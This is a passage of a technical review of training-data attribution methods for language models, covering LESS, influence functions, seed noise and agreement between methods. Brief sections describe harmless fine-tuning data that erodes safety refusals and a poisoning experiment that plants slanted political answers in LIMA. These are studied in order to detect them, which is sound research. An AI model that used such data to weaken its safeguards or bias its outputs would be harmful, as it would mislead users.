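$$\text{corrected cosine} = \frac{\text{measured average cosine}}{\sqrt{c_A \times c_B}}.$$ Suppose $c_A$ is 0.25, $c_B$ is 0.16 and the measured average is 0.08. The square root is 0.2, so the corrected cosine is 0.4, a substantial alignment that the raw figure would have hidden.

| What the two datasets share | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|
| Class of format, but not task | about 0.4 |
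| Task, but not class of format | about 0 |
| Neither | −0.001 |

The last row averages 280 pairs of datasets, and no pair had a similarity above 0.03. Two sets of mathematics problems with different answer formats were therefore about as dissimilar as a set of mathematics problems and a set of trivia questions whose answer formats also differed.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in eight models from four families, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. They also found it at ten checkpoints of Pythia, at ten checkpoints of OLMo from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens into pretraining, and after each stage of OLMo's later training. Since the pattern already appears during pretraining, instruction tuning doesn't create it.

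The experiment may exaggerate the effect of format, because in six of its seven formats the answer is a single word, letter or digit. The gradient of the loss on "B" mostly reflects how to produce "B" and carries little information about the subject of the question. A full sentence or a worked solution would carry more content, but the experiment included neither. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that five English benchmarks and three classes of format are a narrow basis for their conclusions.

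The experiment also compares whole datasets. At most 64 of the 4,096 pairs match a question with itself in another format, so the result does not rule out that gradients contain information about content. In the paraphrase test by Hinterleitner and colleagues, cosine similarity nearly always identified the original among similar candidates. Format seems to dominate when candidates differ in format, but content can still determine the ranking among candidates with the same format.

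### The formats that LESS selected

Kim and colleagues next examined the selections that Xia and colleagues had released, which contain 13,533 examples for each target and random seed. They sorted the examples by format using rules that agreed with hand labels on 27 of 30 examples. The ratio in the table is a format's share of the selection divided by its share of the pool.

| Target | Target's own format | Share of pool | Ratio | Approximate share of selection |
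|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Letter | 0.9% | 3.7 | 3% |
| BBH | Chain-of-thought (written-out reasoning) | 3.2% | 2.4 | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 | 48% |

All three selections contain more of the target's own format than a random selection would, and this held across the three seeds. Letter answers are 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the pool, but they still make up only about 3% of the selection. LESS selected roughly 18% of the pool's letter-answer examples, compared with 5% of the pool as a whole, so it left out most of the examples in MMLU's format. Long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection. Most of the MMLU selection must therefore be other short answers, and the length bias described earlier could explain part of that.

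The figure for BBH depends on the sorting rules. These rules labelled only 6% of the CoT collection as chain-of-thought, because most of its explanations lack the phrases the rules match. When Kim and colleagues counted the whole collection as chain-of-thought, the ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.7. Chain-of-thought examples would then also make up nearly two thirds of the BBH selection instead of 8%.

The audit alone can't show that format caused the selections, because multiple-choice examples in the pool may also test the kind of knowledge that MMLU tests. The controlled experiment is better evidence about the cause, but it covered only lettered choices, one of the three formats in the table.

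### Why matching the format can still help

Kim and colleagues accept that LESS raises benchmark scores, and that training on data in the target's format often does so, but they dispute the explanation for LESS's gains. A model that knows an answer can lose marks by explaining it at length when the test requires a letter, and examples in the right format can correct this. In the Bengali case, matching the form of the answer steered LESS away from Bengali texts that would have taught the model a different task.

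Gradient-based selection is more likely to choose unhelpful training examples when the target examples and the useful training data differ in format. Suppose a hospital wants a model to explain drug interactions, but its only target examples are multiple-choice exam questions. A ranking driven by format would put quizzes on unrelated subjects above written explanations of drug interactions. A developer can reduce this risk by writing target examples that match how people will use the model.

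Format can also affect behaviour beyond test scores. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for harmless fine-tuning examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. In one search of Alpaca, a set of general instructions, 45 of the top 100 matches asked for a list. In another search, using different harmful examples, 32 of the top 100 were mathematics or unit-conversion questions. About half of the top matches from Dolly had answers that began as lists.

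Fine-tuning on these examples made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests than fine-tuning on random examples did, even though none of them shared a subject with the harmful ones. A reader checking the matches for relevance would probably have dismissed them as errors. Matches based on form can therefore be valid, although form is a poor guide to which examples contain harmful content.

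### Where expressed confidence comes from

A developer may also want to know why a model expresses high confidence in an answer. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked models a question, then the probability that their answer was correct. For each exchange, they used BM25 to retrieve ten training texts related to the question and answer, and ten related to the request for a probability. They compared gradients by cosine similarity and counted how often a text from the first group scored higher than one from the second.

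| Model | Wins for content texts per win for confidence texts |
|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 |

A ratio of 0.78 means that the content texts ranked higher in about 44% of the comparisons. The researchers suggest that the largest model may have learned to imitate confident language without grounding its confidence in relevant content. The two smaller models showed the opposite pattern, so the results don't show that form outweighs content in general.

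The scores may not isolate confidence well either. The query's gradient covered the whole exchange, including the question and answer, and leaving out the model's stated probability barely changed the ratios (0.75, 1.17 and 1.41). The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the scores depend little on the confidence the model expressed. BM25 had also limited the comparison to texts that shared words with the exchange.

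The results show that looking only at the top match can be misleading. For OLMo-7B, the most influential text was about confidence more than half the time, even though content texts were more influential in most comparisons.

### Pretraining documents that show a method

The best evidence that attribution scores can follow content comes from a study of pretraining data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC influence functions to score 5 million documents for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The queries were the models' own answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematics problems, including their step-by-step working.

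If a document teaches a method, it should help with every problem that uses the method, whatever numbers the problem contains. Ruis and colleagues therefore measured how well a document's score on one question predicted its score on another. For the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two questions about the slope of a line and 0.06 between two factual questions.

They also wrote control questions that look like the slope questions but need no calculation. For example, one says the slope is −22 and then asks for the slope. The scores for these controls had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for the real slope questions, so similar wording in the prompt can't explain most of the 0.32 correlation.

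The top documents support this interpretation. Code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model, and for all 20 with the 35B model. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model. For mathematics problems, the answer almost never appeared there, although the documents contained the answers to many of the intermediate steps.

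Format still accounts for part of the correlation. The models' answers to one pair of slope questions had the same steps and result, but one had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was 0.55. Pairs that also matched in layout reached about 0.9. Unrelated questions about the symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both had short answers containing a quoted word. For linear equations, only 34 of 190 pairs had a higher correlation than the controls could produce, and Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features explain most of that result.

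These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who point out that pretraining documents and fine-tuning examples are different objects of study. Many tokens in a worked solution depend on the method used, and all of them contribute to the gradient, whereas a lettered answer contributes only one token, which does not depend on the method. EK-FAC's correction for curvature may matter too. In a separate fine-tuning test by Ruis and colleagues, removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced accuracy more than removing those that plain gradient similarity ranked highest. Their evidence therefore supports influence functions on long answers more than it supports TracIn or LESS on short ones.

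### Making the ranking less sensitive to form

A developer can measure the problem by rewording the target examples and selecting again. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, did this with five versions of each target set, changing only minor details of wording or layout. They measured overlap as the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either. For LESS, the overlap averaged 48% with Llama-2-7B and 40% with Qwen3-4B. At 48%, two selections of 100 examples would have about 65 in common. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the overlap was only 23% with Llama-2-7B and 18% with Qwen3-4B, although only the wording of the instruction had changed.

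The proposed remedy compares gradients at a single layer, chosen because its updates are large but change little when the wording changes. It then combines the resulting ranking with one from a text-embedding model. The chosen layers were always near the middle of the network. The average overlap rose to 58% with Llama and 49% with Qwen, and most of the gain came from the choice of layer.

Overlap alone is not enough, since a method that ignored the target would score 100%. Training on the new selections beat training on random ones by an average of 2.1 points with Llama and 1.0 with Qwen. The improvement over LESS was statistically significant only with Llama.

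Another approach is to remove the gradient directions that most candidates share. *DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied long written solutions to mathematics problems, which already have similar formats. Fifty directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation in the candidates' gradients. Rankings based only on those directions could be matched to the correct one of five targets 56% of the time, compared with 71% for rankings based on what remained after removing them and 20% for guessing.

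Models trained on 10,000 solutions selected this way averaged 60.7 on eight mathematics tests, against 57.0 for LESS and 55.0 for random selection. Choosing the longest solutions gave 58.7, so LESS also scored below a baseline that uses no gradients. The new method also includes a topic filter and a different scoring rule, so removing shared directions may not account for all of its advantage.

*Concept Influence* changes the query instead. An ordinary query is a particular text, whose gradient reflects its wording and incidental details as well as the behaviour under investigation. The alternative is to ask which training examples strengthen a concept inside the model. The concept is a direction $v$ among the model's internal vectors, which researchers can find by training a simple classifier to detect it. If $a(q)$ is the internal vector for a query $q$ at a chosen layer, the concept's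 strength is $f_v(q) = v \cdot a(q)$, and the score of a training example is

$$\text{score}(z) = -\nabla f_v(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

This is an influence function that uses the gradient of the concept's strength instead of the gradient of the query's loss. The minus sign, which the paper's formula omits, makes the score positive for examples that strengthen the concept, because training moves the parameters against $\nabla L(z)$.

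In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. The concept version of influence functions, which used a direction for "evil", found groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

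Retraining gave stronger evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each made up half of harmless examples and half of harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. On all four, removing the examples that the concept version ranked highest and then retraining reduced harmful behaviour more than removing those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest. The two methods took almost the same time.

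A simpler filter, which takes the dot product of $v$ with a training example's internal vector and needs no gradients, was 20 times faster. It sometimes failed completely on mathematics solutions with deliberate mistakes, where the training text looks nothing like the harmful behaviour. But it outperformed every other method on Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations. A model trained on only the 5% of conversations that the filter rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and scored 0.8 instead of 2.3 for harmful behaviour on a 100-point scale.

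The concept version may still favour some answer formats because it replaces only the query's gradient. The training example's loss gradient is still used, and it reflects the form of that example's answer. The experiments show that a concept can be a better query than a single text, but they did not vary format and content separately, so they don't show how much of the format effect remains.

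## How much rankings change between training runs and between methods

Rewording a target example or retraining the model on the same data can change which training examples LESS selects. A number called the seed usually determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the training examples, so a new seed changes both the model and the ranking. Two attribution methods can also rank the same examples differently for the same model.

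### When the noise is larger than the effect

Suppose that removing one example raises a query's loss by 0.001, averaged over many training runs. Suppose also that the query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs that differ only in their seed. If we train $n$ models with the example and $n$ without it, and compare the two average losses, the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma \sqrt{2/n}},$$

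where $\delta$ is the true effect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With one model of each kind, the noise is 28 times as large as the effect. The table extends the calculation to larger groups, on the simplifying assumption that the effects of the examples add up.

| Examples removed | True effect | Ratio with one run of each kind | Chance of getting the direction right | Runs of each kind for a ratio of 2 |
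|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 51% | 3,200 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 64% | 32 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.5 | over 99.9% | 1 |

A single retraining therefore tells us almost nothing about one example, but it can tell us a lot about a hundred.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this noise on image classifiers small enough to retrain many times. They used 150 training images of three handwritten digits, and 500 training images from CIFAR-10. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they compared ten runs with the training image and ten without, using the last five checkpoints of each run. They calculated a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they saw. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect.

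The average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10 when the starting parameters varied, and 0.025 and 0.49 when only the composition of the batches varied. The noise also grew with model size. With only the batches varying, the average for the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.79 for a much larger image model tuned with LoRA. One example in 150 should matter more than one passage among hundreds of millions, so the effect of a single pretraining passage is probably even harder to detect.

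A minority of pairs had effects that were distinguishable from the noise, and most of the experiments contained such pairs. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for pairs like these.

### How much the scores change with the seed

Gradient scores can be more stable between training runs than the measured effect of removing a training example. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 training images. They changed one source of randomness at a time and trained with four seeds. For each of 200 test images, they compared the rankings from every pair of runs. Each cell in the table gives the rank correlation over the whole list, followed by the share of the top 10% that the two runs had in common. Two unrelated rankings would share 10% on average.

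| Score | New starting parameters | New order of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.04 (19%) | 0.05 (17%) |
| Influence function | 0.01 (26%) | 0.07 (33%) |
| TracIn's exact score, from every step | 0.69 (55%) | 0.43 (19%) |
| TracInCP | 0.83 (56%) | 0.95 (79%) |
| Dot product at the end of training | 0.66 (59%) | 0.77 (82%) |
| Cosine at the end of training | 0.87 (55%) | 0.96 (71%) |

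TracInCP was far more stable than retraining, but changing the starting parameters still replaced 44 of its top 100 images. The exact score, as its definition suggests, depended much more on the order of the data than TracInCP did.

A ranking can change with the seed and still be correct. *f-INE* describes two training runs on handwritten digits that differed only in the order of two images of the same class. TracIn scored one of them 9.86 when it came first and 3.87 when it came second. Both scores could be correct, since the model may learn from the first image what it would otherwise have learned from the second. Explaining a particular model therefore requires that model's own ranking, but someone deciding which data to drop before the next training run needs examples that stay near the top whatever the seed.

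K and Søgaard recommend averaging each example's scores over several runs. They tested the averaged scores by using them to search for training images that an attacker had planted. Averaging improved all the methods, and TracIn with averaged scores performed best across two datasets. The methods whose scores varied least between runs did worst on this task, so stability alone was a poor guide to how well a method performed.

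Scores for large groups of text vary much less. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, each trained several times with different seeds. Every run showed much the same changes over training in which kinds of text contributed most and least, except one run in which training had partly failed. The order of the data seemed to matter slightly more than the starting parameters, the reverse of the results on small image classifiers. Developers can therefore trust claims about a whole category of text more than claims about one document.

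### Influence as a statistical test

Averaging an example's influence over training runs can hide differences that matter. *f-INE* describes two suspect training examples whose removal raises a model's accuracy by the same average amount, 0.1 points. Removing the first gives that gain in every run, but removing the second raises accuracy by 1 point in a tenth of the runs and otherwise has no effect. A developer who plans to train once should remove the first, while one who plans to train many times and keep the best model should remove the second.

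The paper therefore defines influence by how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. Such a test can make two kinds of error. If $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms and $\beta$ is the rate of missed effects, the score is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the model's output follows a bell curve in both cases, $\mu$ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test would detect an example with $\mu = 0.2$ only 7% of the time, and one with $\mu = 2$ about 64% of the time.

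The paper proves that a single number is enough to describe how two distributions differ in the limit of many small training steps, though not in general. This happens for the same reason that sums of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve. The effects of single steps accumulate with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred steps with $\mu = 0.2$ each give a total of at most $0.2 \times \sqrt{100} = 2$.

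Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the f-INE algorithm uses the checkpoints of one run. At each checkpoint, it measures the average gradient similarity between the query and a random batch that includes the example, then does the same for a batch without it. It subtracts the corresponding similarities for a second model, trained alongside the first, to remove trends common to both. It then looks for the threshold that best separates the two resulting sets of numbers. LESS uses similar gradients but only averages an example's similarity over the checkpoints.

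To compare f-INE with LESS, the researchers added instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden and abortion, 50 for each topic, to a small instruction dataset called LIMA. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the poisoned data. Negative answers to test questions rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, so the poisoning had worked. Using 100 checkpoints and three training runs, they checked how many of the planted instructions each method ranked near the top. For Biden, f-INE placed more than 60% of them in the top 20% of its ranking and LESS placed 44%, while a random ranking would be expected to place 20%.

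One of the planted answers was a story about Biden's childhood in Scranton that mentioned "a certain cynicism". f-INE ranked it in the top 10%, while LESS scored it close to zero. The story's similarity to the query was very high at a few checkpoints, but averaging across checkpoints hid this and gave an unremarkable value.

The researchers also measured the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an example's score across the three runs divided by the absolute value of its average score. Over the whole dataset, it was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. Part of this gap may arise because the coefficient becomes very large when an average score is close to zero. LESS scores can be close to zero, but f-INE scores seldom are, because f-INE reports the most extreme value over all thresholds.

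The overlap between top-ranked sets (the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either) doesn't have this problem. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *f-INE* reports an average overlap between runs of 0.56 for TracIn, 0.57 for influence functions, 0.74 for TRAK and 0.94 for f-INE. For sets of 100 examples, an overlap of 0.56 means that two runs share about 72 examples, and an overlap of 0.94 means that they share about 97.

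These results support testing over averaging, but the algorithm measures variation between the checkpoints of one run, which is only a substitute for variation between runs. It also still ranked nearly 40% of the planted Biden instructions outside the top fifth, so someone who reads only the top ten examples could easily miss the pattern.

### Influence on a whole distribution of models

Removing an example can also change how much trained models differ from one another. Suppose a query's loss is 1.0 in every run that includes the example, but without it the loss is 0.5 in half of the runs and 1.5 in the other half. Removing the example leaves the average loss unchanged but makes the loss in any single run harder to predict.

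*Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats training as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is missing. The change can be in the average, variance or overall shape. The paper measures changes in shape with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example above, the average stays the same, the variance rises from 0 to 0.25, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 because every outcome moves by 0.5.

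The choice of measure can change which example ranks first. In a curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much less certain, and that point ranked first by Wasserstein distance. Among images of handwritten digits, the researchers looked for ones whose removal would make the model's output vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed the predicted change. A developer who wants repeatable results could use this kind of search, and a ranking by average effect can't replace it.

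A developer trains several models on the full data and, for each one, estimates how its parameters would shift if a given example were missing. The shifted models approximate samples of what retraining without the example would produce, so the method doesn't require that retraining. The paper proves that, under assumptions that include a shrinking learning rate, influence functions give nearly the same shift as tracking the example's effect through the whole training run. On the concrete data, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training. All these experiments used small models, and training a large model even a few times may be impractical.

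### Whether methods agree on the same model

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, applied 12 methods to the same trained models, so the methods could not disagree because of different seeds. They fine-tuned seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters once on each of five datasets, which gave 35 models, and scored 1,000 random documents in each setting.

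| Family | Methods compared |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Raw, scaled to unit length, adjusted for Adam, adjusted with an approximate inverse Hessian |
| The model's internal vectors | Last token, average over tokens, attention patterns |
| Separate text-embedding models | Two models |
| Word overlap | BM25 and two simpler measures |

The measures of agreement included rank correlation over the 1,000 documents and a pairwise test. The test checks whether one method's scores can predict which of two randomly chosen documents another method ranks higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

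Gradient methods mostly predicted well which of two documents another gradient method would rank higher. Agreement was weakest on general instruction data, where the Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted scores agreed on only 56% of pairs, compared with roughly 67% to 76% on the other datasets. However, the average rank correlation between gradient similarity and the Hessian-based method was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth interpret these results as agreement on the relative importance of individual documents but not on the full ranking.

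That interpretation has a mathematical problem, because two rankings for the same query can't agree strongly on random pairs and also have no correlation. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so if two rankings put 75% of random pairs in the same order, their correlation must be 0.5.

Both findings can hold on average because the pairwise test fits a weight for each query that converts one method's scores into predictions of the other's choices. The weight can be negative, so two rankings in exactly opposite orders get a perfect result. The table shows an invented case with four documents.

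| Query | Order by gradient similarity | Order by the Hessian-based method | Rank correlation | Pairwise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | D, C, B, A | −1 | 100% |
| Average | | | 0 | 100% |

High pairwise accuracy with negligible average correlation implies that the methods agree on some queries and rank examples in opposite orders on others. A difference in sign conventions may contribute, because the influence function formula in the study has a minus sign that the gradient similarity formula lacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that this difference produced a strong negative correlation between the two kinds of score. But a minus sign alone would reverse the ranking for every query, making the average correlation strongly negative instead of negligible. The rough approximation of the Hessian may also contribute.

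For someone who reads only the top ten, the worst disagreement is a reversal, in which one method's proponents are the other's opponents. High accuracy on the pairwise test does not rule this out. The test also provides little information about the top of the list. Of 2,000 random pairs from 1,000 documents, only about 40 include a top-ten document, and on average fewer than one contains two.

A low rank correlation between two methods doesn't prove that their top tens differ. Suppose both methods put the same ten documents first in the same order and arrange the other 990 at random. Their rank correlation would be only 0.03. This matters for random samples of training data, because most documents in them probably have little to do with any given query. However, Schoenegger and Roth also used a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, and it showed no strong agreement among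 the gradient methods. Different gradient methods therefore probably produce different top tens, although a direct comparison could show otherwise.

Agreement between methods from different families was low. Among these pairings, only those between word overlap and text embeddings exceeded 65% on the pairwise test. The researchers also compared the five nearest neighbours of selected documents by hand. Even for the document on which they agreed most in each dataset, raw gradients and BM25 shared only one or two of the five. Raw gradients and a text-embedding model shared two to four. BM25 often matched repeated instruction templates, while gradients sometimes grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date.

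Selections with little overlap can still push a model in related directions, as those of LESS and LESSER did. Zhang and colleagues measured this by comparing the average gradients of batches from different selections. Two random batches of 128 examples had a median cosine of 0.81 because all the data pushed the model in a common direction, so without a random baseline, almost any two methods would have seemed to agree. After they removed this direction, the similarity between LESSER and LESS batches was 58% to 66% of the similarity between two separate LESS batches.

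### Checks a user can run

The quickest check is to test whether the ranking is reversed. For each top-ranked example, the user starts from the checkpoint that produced the score, takes a small training step on that example, and measures the change in the query's loss. If the loss rises for most of these examples, the software may be listing opponents as proponents.

The next check is to repeat the training with at least three seeds, changing both the starting parameters and the data order, and count how many of the top k examples recur. Two random sets of ten from 10,000 examples would share 0.01 examples on average, so sharing three is strong evidence of a real signal, even though the other seven differ. It helps to report how many runs had each example in the top ten, then rank by average score if the aim is to choose data for future models. With LoRA, the starting parameters to vary are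 those of the added matrices.

The overlap between top-ranked examples is more informative here than a correlation over the whole list. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang reused training gradients from 40 steps earlier in the same run. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 with fully recomputed scores, but the top 10% missed 10% to 22% of the examples in the recomputed top 10%.

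A ranking can be stable across seeds and still select poor training data, so repeating the ranking doesn't reveal the problem. In the same study, the pool was half school mathematics problems from GSM8K and half general instructions from Dolly, and the target was GSM8K. With all three seeds, the top 1,000 examples were all mathematics problems, and the model trained on them scored 13 points below one trained on a random selection.

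Running BM25 on the same query takes little extra computation. If it returns the same top ten examples as the gradient method, the gradients have added little to that search. If the lists differ, the user should read the examples that only the gradient method found and check whether they plausibly relate to the query. Low overlap doesn't show which method is right, since BM25 has beaten gradient methods on some tests.

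The most direct test of a ranking is to retrain the model twice, once without the top-ranked examples and once without a random set of the same size. The random set should match the top-ranked set in length and source, so that both models lose similar amounts and kinds of text. Training a third model without BM25's top examples would show whether the gradients improve on BM25 enough to justify computing them. Removing a group of examples works better than removing one, because a single example's effect is too small to detect and near-copies can make up for its absence.

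Each of these models needs several training runs. When Su, Zhang and Zhang retrained on the same selected data with new seeds, GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. With that much variation, detecting a true 5-point difference between two models at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 would take six runs of each model.

Such a test can also show that surprising results are real. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study of 15 grammatical patterns in which researchers removed highly ranked sentences that did not contain the pattern. Accuracy fell more than when they removed a random set of the same size, so sentences that a reader might have dismissed as errors had helped the model learn the pattern.
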